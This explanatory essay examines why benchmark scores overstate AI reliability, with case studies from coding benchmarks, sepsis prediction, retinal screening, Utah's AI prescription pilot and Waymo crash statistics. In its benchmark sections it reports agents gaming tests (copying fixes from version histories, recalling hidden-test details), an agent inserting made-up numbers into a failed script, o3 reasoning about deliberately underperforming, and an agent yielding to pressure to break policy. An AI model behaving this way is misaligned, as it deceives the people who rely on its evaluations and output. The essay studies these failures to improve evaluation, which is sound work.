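If 50 of the 1,000 answers in an invoice test's answer key are wrong, a model that reads every invoice correctly will score 95%. A model that reads 99% of them correctly will score about 94%, because it loses about 1 percentage point to its own mistakes and 5 to errors in the key.

A higher score would be worse news. A model that scores 99% disagrees with the key on only ten invoices, so it must have repeated at least 40 of the key's 50 mistakes. Its true error rate is therefore at least 4%. More generally, if the model disagrees with the key on a share d of cases and the key is wrong on a share e, then:

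|d − e| ≤ true error rate ≤ d + e

With a score of 95%, both shares are 5%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. No score on this test can show that a model is 99% reliable.

The firm can correct the test by checking the original invoice whenever the model and the key disagree. For the 99% accurate model, that means checking about 60 invoices. This would still miss cases in which both made the same mistake. To show with 95% confidence that shared mistakes affect fewer than 1% of the invoices on which the model and key agree, the firm would have to recheck a random sample of 299 of those invoices and find no errors.

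In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to see which failures remained. The resulting "platinum" benchmarks have as few wrong labels and ambiguous questions as possible. Leading models still failed some elementary-school word problems, so wrong labels did not account for all of the earlier errors. The researchers also found that noise in the labels had hidden kinds of question that the models consistently got wrong.

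Those models are now old, and newer ones may answer the same questions correctly. But the study shows why it is risky to assume that the last few percent of errors are due to mistakes in the answer key.

### Testing the same model somewhere else

In an external validation, researchers test a finished model on people, places or judges that its developers did not use.

The best-known case in medicine is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems, sold the model to hundreds of American hospitals. Epic had reported that a patient with sepsis would get a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found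 that this happened 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

These figures are for the original version. In 2022 Epic released a revised version that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. This should reduce the mismatch between the developer's data and the hospital's, but each hospital then has a slightly different model, so a validation at one hospital is weaker evidence of how well the model works at another.

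A language model's measured performance can depend as much on who judges its work as on where it is used. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for METR, examined whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified's automated tests would satisfy the software's maintainers. Four active maintainers, hired from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems and decided whether they would accept each one, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

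The researchers also slipped in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers' verdicts are evidently noisy too, so the researchers divided every acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests. Averaged over five models, the automated tests' pass rate was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Some rejected solutions were merely untidy, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug.

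Whitfill and colleagues caution that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. But one attempt without feedback is the relevant condition for unsupervised use, because nobody returns the code for revision.

The maintainers also looked at a few solutions that had failed the automated tests, and found a valid one for only one problem in 27. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had selected problems on which o3 struggled. Also, even if a test could reject correct solutions, the solutions it did reject may have been wrong.

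### Leakage and tuning

Leakage occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because the problems and repairs are public. OpenAI tested for leakage by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit memorized material. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the line numbers of the change from only a problem's identification number.

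Leakage is especially damaging when the tests are faulty, because a memorised solution includes arbitrary details that the tests may require but a correct solution could leave out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, including one that required a parameter the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

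Developers can also fit a system to a test without training on it, by trying many versions and reporting the best. If 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 90%, and their results on a 500-task test vary independently, the best will score about 92.5% on average. On fresh tasks it would average 90%. Developers can vary the program around the model in this way. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis in which changes to that program raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by as much as 20%. Some of that gain may be real, but a customer who runs the model in a different program won't necessarily get it.

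A firm can guard against both problems with a test set that it writes itself, keeps private and uses only once. If it uses the results to choose between models or settings, it needs new questions to measure how well the chosen one performs.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut helps a model get the right answer in testing but does not work in use. Epic's sepsis model may have relied on one. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, again used records from Michigan and varied which predictions they counted. With predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently picked up signs that doctors already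 suspected sepsis. Such signs improve its score on old records but cannot help it warn doctors before they suspect sepsis themselves.

AI agents can find shortcuts during a test. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples in which agents found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in blog posts, or looked up the finished repair in a project's version history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the SWE-bench Pro benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

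Other shortcuts produce false results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an agent using the model DeepSeek-V3 had to reproduce a scientific result by running the original code. When the script failed, the agent edited it to include made-up numbers.

The final score doesn't show how an agent reached its answer, so Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to read the logs, which record what the agent saw and did. The logs are so long that language models have to read most of them, and one objection is that this replaces one unreliable measure with another. On τ-bench, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24, but they also flagged 12 and 9 sound tasks, respectively. That is accurate enough to choose which tasks a person should check, but not to remove tasks automatically.

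### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can have the same score on a test free of leakage and shortcuts and still behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called the cause underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training data and score equally well on the test, and nothing in the process selects the one that will work elsewhere.

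One of their examples is an epidemic. In its early weeks, cases grow at the infection rate minus the recovery rate. An infection rate of 0.5 per day with a recovery rate of 0.3 fits the early data as well as 0.3 with 0.1, since both differences are 0.2. But the standard epidemic model predicts that about 68% of the population will eventually be infected under the first pair of rates and about 94% under the second. More data from the early weeks would hardly help to tell the two pairs apart.

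D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained several networks to detect eye disease, using the same data and method and changing only the random numbers used to start training. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied much more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. A hospital with that camera could therefore get a good or bad network by chance, and could not tell which it had from the usual test score.

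Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI agents. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5 on the sound airline tasks. But in 13 of those tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy, and GPT-4 Turbo did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sample is small, but the difference would matter a great deal to an airline whose customers learned to press for refunds.

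The remedy is to add requirements until the models that pass are alike in the ways that matter. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives the example of a car that must "detect a pedestrian in the road". Engineers have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away the car must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. Each requirement then needs its own test. This works for differences that someone has thought of, such as a new camera, but a test score cannot reveal unanticipated differences.

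### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated how likely each was to be a test, and it ranked a test above a real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

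Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that models sometimes do. Kirgis and colleagues recount an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned in writing that a high score on physics questions would count against it, and that it should give wrong answers on purpose. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its final answer looked the same as that of a model that had never considered it. These are selected transcripts, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

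The worry for a guarantee is that a model may behave better in tests than in use. If a model broke a rule in 1% of real cases but never when it recognised a test, and it recognised 80% of tests, testers would measure a rate of 0.2%. If it recognised every test, they would measure zero, and running more tests would not correct the figure. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using real requests with the private details removed, and can compare the results with a checked sample of live work.

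### What benchmarks are good for

Defenders of benchmarks usually argue that ranking models with them takes little effort and that people can repair faulty benchmarks. Scores can be much less accurate for ranking models than for guaranteeing their performance, because an error that lowers every model's score by a similar amount leaves the order intact. With the faulty invoice key, models that are truly 90% and 80% accurate would score about 85.5% and 76%. A buyer would correctly choose the first, even though both scores are wrong.

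In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for the ImageNet benchmark, following the original method as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test, but those that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one. The old test was therefore still useful for choosing a classifier, but a guarantee based on its error rates would have failed on the new images.

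Rankings become unreliable when an error favours some models over others. A model that has memorised the answers to faulty problems can score higher than a better model that has not. Differences between the best models may also be smaller than the noise in the answer key, as they were on SWE-bench Verified by the time OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

Repairing benchmarks takes less work as models improve. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a tool for benchmarks in which a model translates questions into database queries. An AI agent checks each human-written answer by running its own series of queries, then writes a report for an expert. Annotators revise the answer if it is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues accept that better benchmarks would remove many problems, but they expect more capable agents to keep finding shortcuts the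 designers did not foresee.

A firm could reasonably use a public benchmark to choose three candidate models for reading its invoices. To promise an error rate for the one it picks, it would have to test that model on its own invoices and compare the output with answers that someone had checked against the originals.

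## Medical AI that decides without a clinician

In medicine, a company can state its performance claim in advance and then test the software in the kind of clinic where people will use it. The first example is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. No clinician has to interpret the photographs or check the result.

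### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten primary care practices in the United States. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye ran the system after four hours of training. The software checked the quality of each image, prompted staff to retake poor ones, and then reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy, the level at which guidelines recommend seeing a specialist.

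IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial but had no access to the software during it. An outside firm locked the system before the first patient arrived and held the images and results. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these pictures without knowing the software's results.

The researchers set the endpoints in advance, with advice from the FDA. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software clears.

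| Measure | Target | Rate to rule out | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |
| Share of patients with gradable images | None stated | None stated | 96.1% (94.6% to 97.3%) |

The trial had two thresholds for sensitivity, a target of 85% and a formal test against 75%. The measured sensitivity was above the target, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The researchers could rule out a sensitivity below 75%, which was all the formal test required. To rule out anything below 85% with the same number of patients, the software would have had to find about 90% of cases.

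An almost identical version had found 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, so the share of missed cases was about four times as high in real clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the novice operators and partly to a stricter comparison, since the Wisconsin readers could see more than twice as much of the retina as the software.

### What the result means for 1,000 patients

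Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases. Among the 500 analysed patients whom they had not recruited in this way, 97 had more than mild disease, or 19.4%. At that prevalence, screening 1,000 patients would have these results:

| Outcome | Patients | Range implied by the trial's intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Disease found | 163 | |
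| Disease missed | 24 | 16 to 34 |
| Referred without the disease | 72 | 57 to 91 |
| Correctly cleared | 702 | |
| Images not gradable | 39 | 27 to 54 |

About one in 30 of the patients whom the software cleared would have the disease. Most of the missed cases would be less severe. Of the 25 cases the software missed in the trial, only one was an immediate threat to vision according to the photographs. When the researchers also used scans of retinal thickness, which reveal some swelling that photographs do not, they identified 51 cases that immediately threatened vision, of which the software had missed four.

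Guidelines recommend yearly examinations for patients with no or only mild disease, so a missed patient should get another chance to be diagnosed. If misses were independent from one year to the next, the software would miss fewer than 2% of cases twice in a row. But the software may well overlook the same feature of the same eye again.

An ungradable result is a form of abstention. Ten of the 33 trial patients who received one had the disease. If a specialist sees all 33, 88% of the trial patients with the disease reach a specialist, compared with 83% if nobody follows up the ungradable results.

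If the disease were less common, a larger share of the software's referrals would be false, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. At a prevalence of 5%, the software would refer about 42 people with the disease and 85 without it per 1,000 patients, so two thirds of its referrals would be false.

Even so, the software may do better than existing care. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same grading standard. If half of all patients attended and their doctors found 73% of cases, about 37% of people with the disease would get a diagnosis.

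The trial supports these estimates only for the conditions it tested. The FDA authorised the software for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, which matches the people in the trial. The researchers found no significant difference in sensitivity between clinics, but the clinics averaged only about 20 patients with the disease each. If the software found 17 of 20 cases at one clinic, its true sensitivity there could be from 62% to 97%.

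The guarantee also covers only one disease. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them. It isn't designed to detect glaucoma, but a patient it clears might reasonably assume both eyes are healthy.

### Retinal screening after approval

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it. The company accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, which the review calls exceptional, so it has a financial reason to care about errors that it can no longer observe directly. When no specialist looks at the images, the clinic gets no regular feedback on whether the software was right, a drawback that *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also notes.

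Studies outside the original trial show how much measured accuracy depends on the setting and the definition of disease. In a Dutch study described in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard. *Active Learning* cites a much larger evaluation of EyeArt, a competing system, on 30,405 consecutive visits to the English screening programme. EyeArt found 95.7% of the cases that needed referral. This is higher than IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.2% in the original trial, but it does not show that EyeArt is better, because the two studies had different patients and reference standards.

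*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) combined three prospective studies of the AEYE-DS system, with more than 1,200 patients. Like the IDx-DR trial, the studies compared the software with a panel of experts at a reading centre, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. If the disease were as common as it was among the 500 IDx-DR patients, 1,200 patients would include about 230 cases. That is enough to measure a sensitivity near 87% to within about four percentage points, which is only slightly more precise than the IDx-DR trial.

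Many other studies leave out patients with poor images. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* tested an offline system in a general outpatient department in Liberia, where specialists are scarce, but it covered only one centre and assessed accuracy only on gradable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of research in poorer countries in which nearly 31 studies had excluded ungradable images. Accuracy figures from such studies don't reflect how often the system abstains.

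The benefit of autonomous screening may come as much from convenience as from accuracy. In ACCESS, a randomised trial also cited in *Active Learning*, it raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%. But an examination prevents blindness only if the patients who need treatment then go to a specialist.

### Planned changes to a model

A trial of one locked version provides no direct evidence about the next version. When the maker of IDx-DR adapted its system to a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study at eight primary care practices in 2023, again with FDA advice on the endpoints. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the new camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast, and captures less of the retina. The image-quality software stayed essentially the same, but the images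 it processed were different. The company registered the study's endpoints on 29 March, 26 days after enrolment began, so the registration alone does not show that they were fixed in advance.

Since December 2022, American law has let companies include a predetermined change control plan in their application for a medical device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, what results the new version must achieve and what risks the changes bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

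Such a plan extends a guarantee from one version to every version that passes the agreed test, so the pass mark has to be chosen carefully. If the plan allows each version to be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, a system that starts at 87% sensitivity could fall to 77% after five updates without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum sensitivity prevents this. The company also needs fresh test images for each update.

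### Signing off normal chest X-rays

Software that signs off normal chest X-rays without a radiologist has a broader task than retinal screening software. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* notes that most chest X-ray software looks for specific problems, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. To call a scan normal, a program has to rule out every relevant abnormality. Such a program could save radiologists time, because only between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The same paper suggests that spending most of the day on normal scans may make radiologists more likely to miss the abnormal ones.

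*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) evaluated qXR, a program made by Qure.ai, on 522 past X-rays from a British hospital trust. Five of the seven researchers worked for Qure.ai. Two radiologists agreed on the right answer for each scan, and 458 were normal. The main measure was negative predictive value, the share of scans the program called normal that really were normal.

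A high negative predictive value can be misleading when most scans are normal. A program that called every scan in this sample normal would score 87.7%, and it would score 99% in a population where 1% of scans showed disease. A buyer also needs to know the share of abnormal scans the program misses. The sample had only 64 abnormal scans, so even a program that caught all of them could have a true miss rate of up to 4.6%, at 95% confidence. In 100,000 similar scans, a miss rate of 4.6% would mean about 560 patients wrongly told that their X-ray was normal.

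The developer can lower the miss rate by making the program sign off fewer scans. Suppose a cautious setting misses 1% of abnormal scans and signs off half of the normal ones. Out of 10,000 scans, 1,200 of them abnormal, the program would sign off 4,412, including 12 abnormal ones. Radiologists would still have to read more than half of the scans.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* examines whether British hospitals could let software report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It finds no established framework for deciding who is accountable when the software makes an error, and notes that hospitals would also have to comply with the rules on medical radiation and data protection. "Normal" also needs an agreed definition, because one radiologist might ignore a harmless old scar that another would report.

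### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing software from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions, and is giving it more autonomy in stages. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The software checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the pill bottle and a database of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health.

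The program can renew about 190 common medicines for up to 90 days. It may not issue new prescriptions, change treatment or renew controlled substances, and it has to pass complicated cases to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
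|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ on these terms. For example, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions for each class of medicine, which would require far more evidence.

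The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the program, but sets no passing thresholds. The state says Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase. Without a threshold, neither the company nor its critics can know in advance what result would keep a doctor in charge.

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as new laboratory results. The program sent the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in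 Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is welcome in a new system.

A second doctor then reviewed the disputed recommendations, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased upwards, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the first doctors approved 910 and second doctors accepted about 60 more. If second doctors had also reviewed the 910 and objected to 5% of them, about 46 more renewals would have been in dispute.

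The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the program had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem and the program doesn't ask about it, both the program and the doctor may approve the renewal. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office considered whether to require access to patients' health records, weighing the benefits against how little information doctors often have when they renew prescriptions. The state has also begun an independent review.

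| | IDx-DR trial | Doctronic pilot, phase one |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Locked | Company may update it |
| Pass marks | Fixed in advance | None in the agreement |
| Reference | Outside experts with better images | Company doctors with the program's own notes |

Doctronic's founders have said they can adjust the program to approve more renewals now that they know where it is overcautious. That could help patients, but the agreement rates would then apply to an older version.

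The first two phases are also too small to reveal rare harms. If none of the first 250 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The list of medicines includes vitamins and blood thinners, and 250 patients is little more than one per medicine. In phase three, if one renewal in 10,000 were dangerous and doctors reviewed 5% of renewals, they would see a dangerous one, on average, only once in 200,000 renewals. Complaints and reports from pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner.

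About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation by users. The office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

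### The dispute over the pilot

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. It objected on medical grounds that each renewal is a new clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice that a treatment has stopped working. Without such an assessment, a patient could stay on a poor treatment for years.

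The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor still approved every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The first point answers the demand for immediate suspension, but the board mainly objects to what happens once doctors stop approving each renewal. The benchmarks offer little assurance about that stage until someone publishes the pass marks.

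Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, raised two further concerns, according to TechTarget. The contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient, and a company may later make large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first faced. The contract preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but neither determines who would be at fault.

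HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the pilot and removed two medicines from the list. In October 2026, the state announced three more pilots. One, from Nolla Health, lets software write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The licensing board met the company before approval and chose the doctor who will oversee the reviews.

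The second pilot, from August AI, covers renewals, as Doctronic's does, and the third uses AI to plan pelvic floor exercises, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Both companies need regulators' written approval before they can reduce human oversight, even after reaching a set number of patients.

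## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Utah's prescription pilots are too small to reveal rare harms. Waymo's robotaxis provide far more evidence. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, the largest field record of a learned system working without on-site human supervision. Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes, and compares the crashes with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance.

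| Crashes involving | Estimate for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Chance alone cannot explain a gap this large. Even with three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, if the human estimate is right. The count may rise, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%. The result depends much more on the human estimate, or benchmark, than on these possible additions.

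### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo calculates the benchmark in four steps:

1. Count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. Divide by the miles that people drove in such vehicles on the same kinds of road.
3. Raise the injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police.
4. Give each part of a city a weight that matches Waymo's share of driving there.

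The first step is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because Waymo does the same. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's count of crashed vehicles with a count of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

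For the third step, Waymo uses an estimate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it counts each reported crash as about 1.47 crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction to the serious-injury and airbag-deployment benchmarks, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

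The fourth step can change the benchmark even more. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, its human benchmark is 5.2.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do, the benchmark underestimates the crash rate of humans driving at the same hours.

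The human average used as a benchmark for Waymo includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. British law instead uses the standard of a careful and competent driver. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction in those crashes would shrink to 64% when measured against them. Waymo answers that comparison with the average shows how its cars affect current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

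Taxi drivers may be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. In a July 2026 report, Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire drivers. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. Waymo knows of no public data for making such a comparison across a wide range of crashes.

Robotaxis are also newer than most cars. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

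Many robotaxis are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't account for most of the reduction in injury crashes.

### The Insurance Institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Their study covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

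Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA during this period, whereas people often don't report a dented bumper. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents by removing duplicates. They then excluded incidents that happened away from public roads, involved a car driven by a person, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

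They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. They gave a definite "yes" for only 25 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate if only those 25 were counted, but 83% higher if all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes in the sample were. However, people fail to report about half of their own crashes, so a complete human count would be about twice as high, which would make Waymo's rate slightly lower than the human rate.

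In Austin, Waymo had 3.60 crashes per million miles, slightly more than the human rate of 3.48. Waymo's figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

The two studies differ most on San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is more than five times the rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated. All the figures below are injury crashes per million miles, including fatal ones:

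| City | Waymo, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | Human rate in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.36 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.28 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.44 |

Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes, which explains a factor of about 1.5 in the difference between the two benchmarks. They also used the whole urban area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Even against the lower human rates in the last column, Waymo would have 48% to 64% fewer injury crashes, a smaller reduction than with its own benchmark. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's count includes injuries that would never have reached a police report.

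The Institute's study used a method independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that reports to NHTSA. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's, but the mix does not show how often crashes happen, so a company with the same mix as Waymo could have a much higher crash rate.

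### Koopman's criticism

Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo's claims are overstated and that it will be years before anyone knows the net effect on safety at scale. He adds that even if Waymo's results were true, they would not apply to other companies.

In June 2024, Waymo's website claimed that its cars were already reducing "traffic injuries and fatalities". *Waymo's Misleading Claim of Saving Lives* (2024) disputed this, and its case is strong on deaths. By the end of that year, Waymo had driven about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have been involved in about one fatal crash over that distance, so even a perfect record could not have shown a reduction. Waymo now accepts that it has too few miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

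The evidence on injuries is much better, though Waymo overstates it. In October, Waymo (2026) called the data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between 183 recorded crashes and an estimated 1,024. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the difference would be about 513. The correction is reasonable, but "at least" is not justified for a figure that depends on it.

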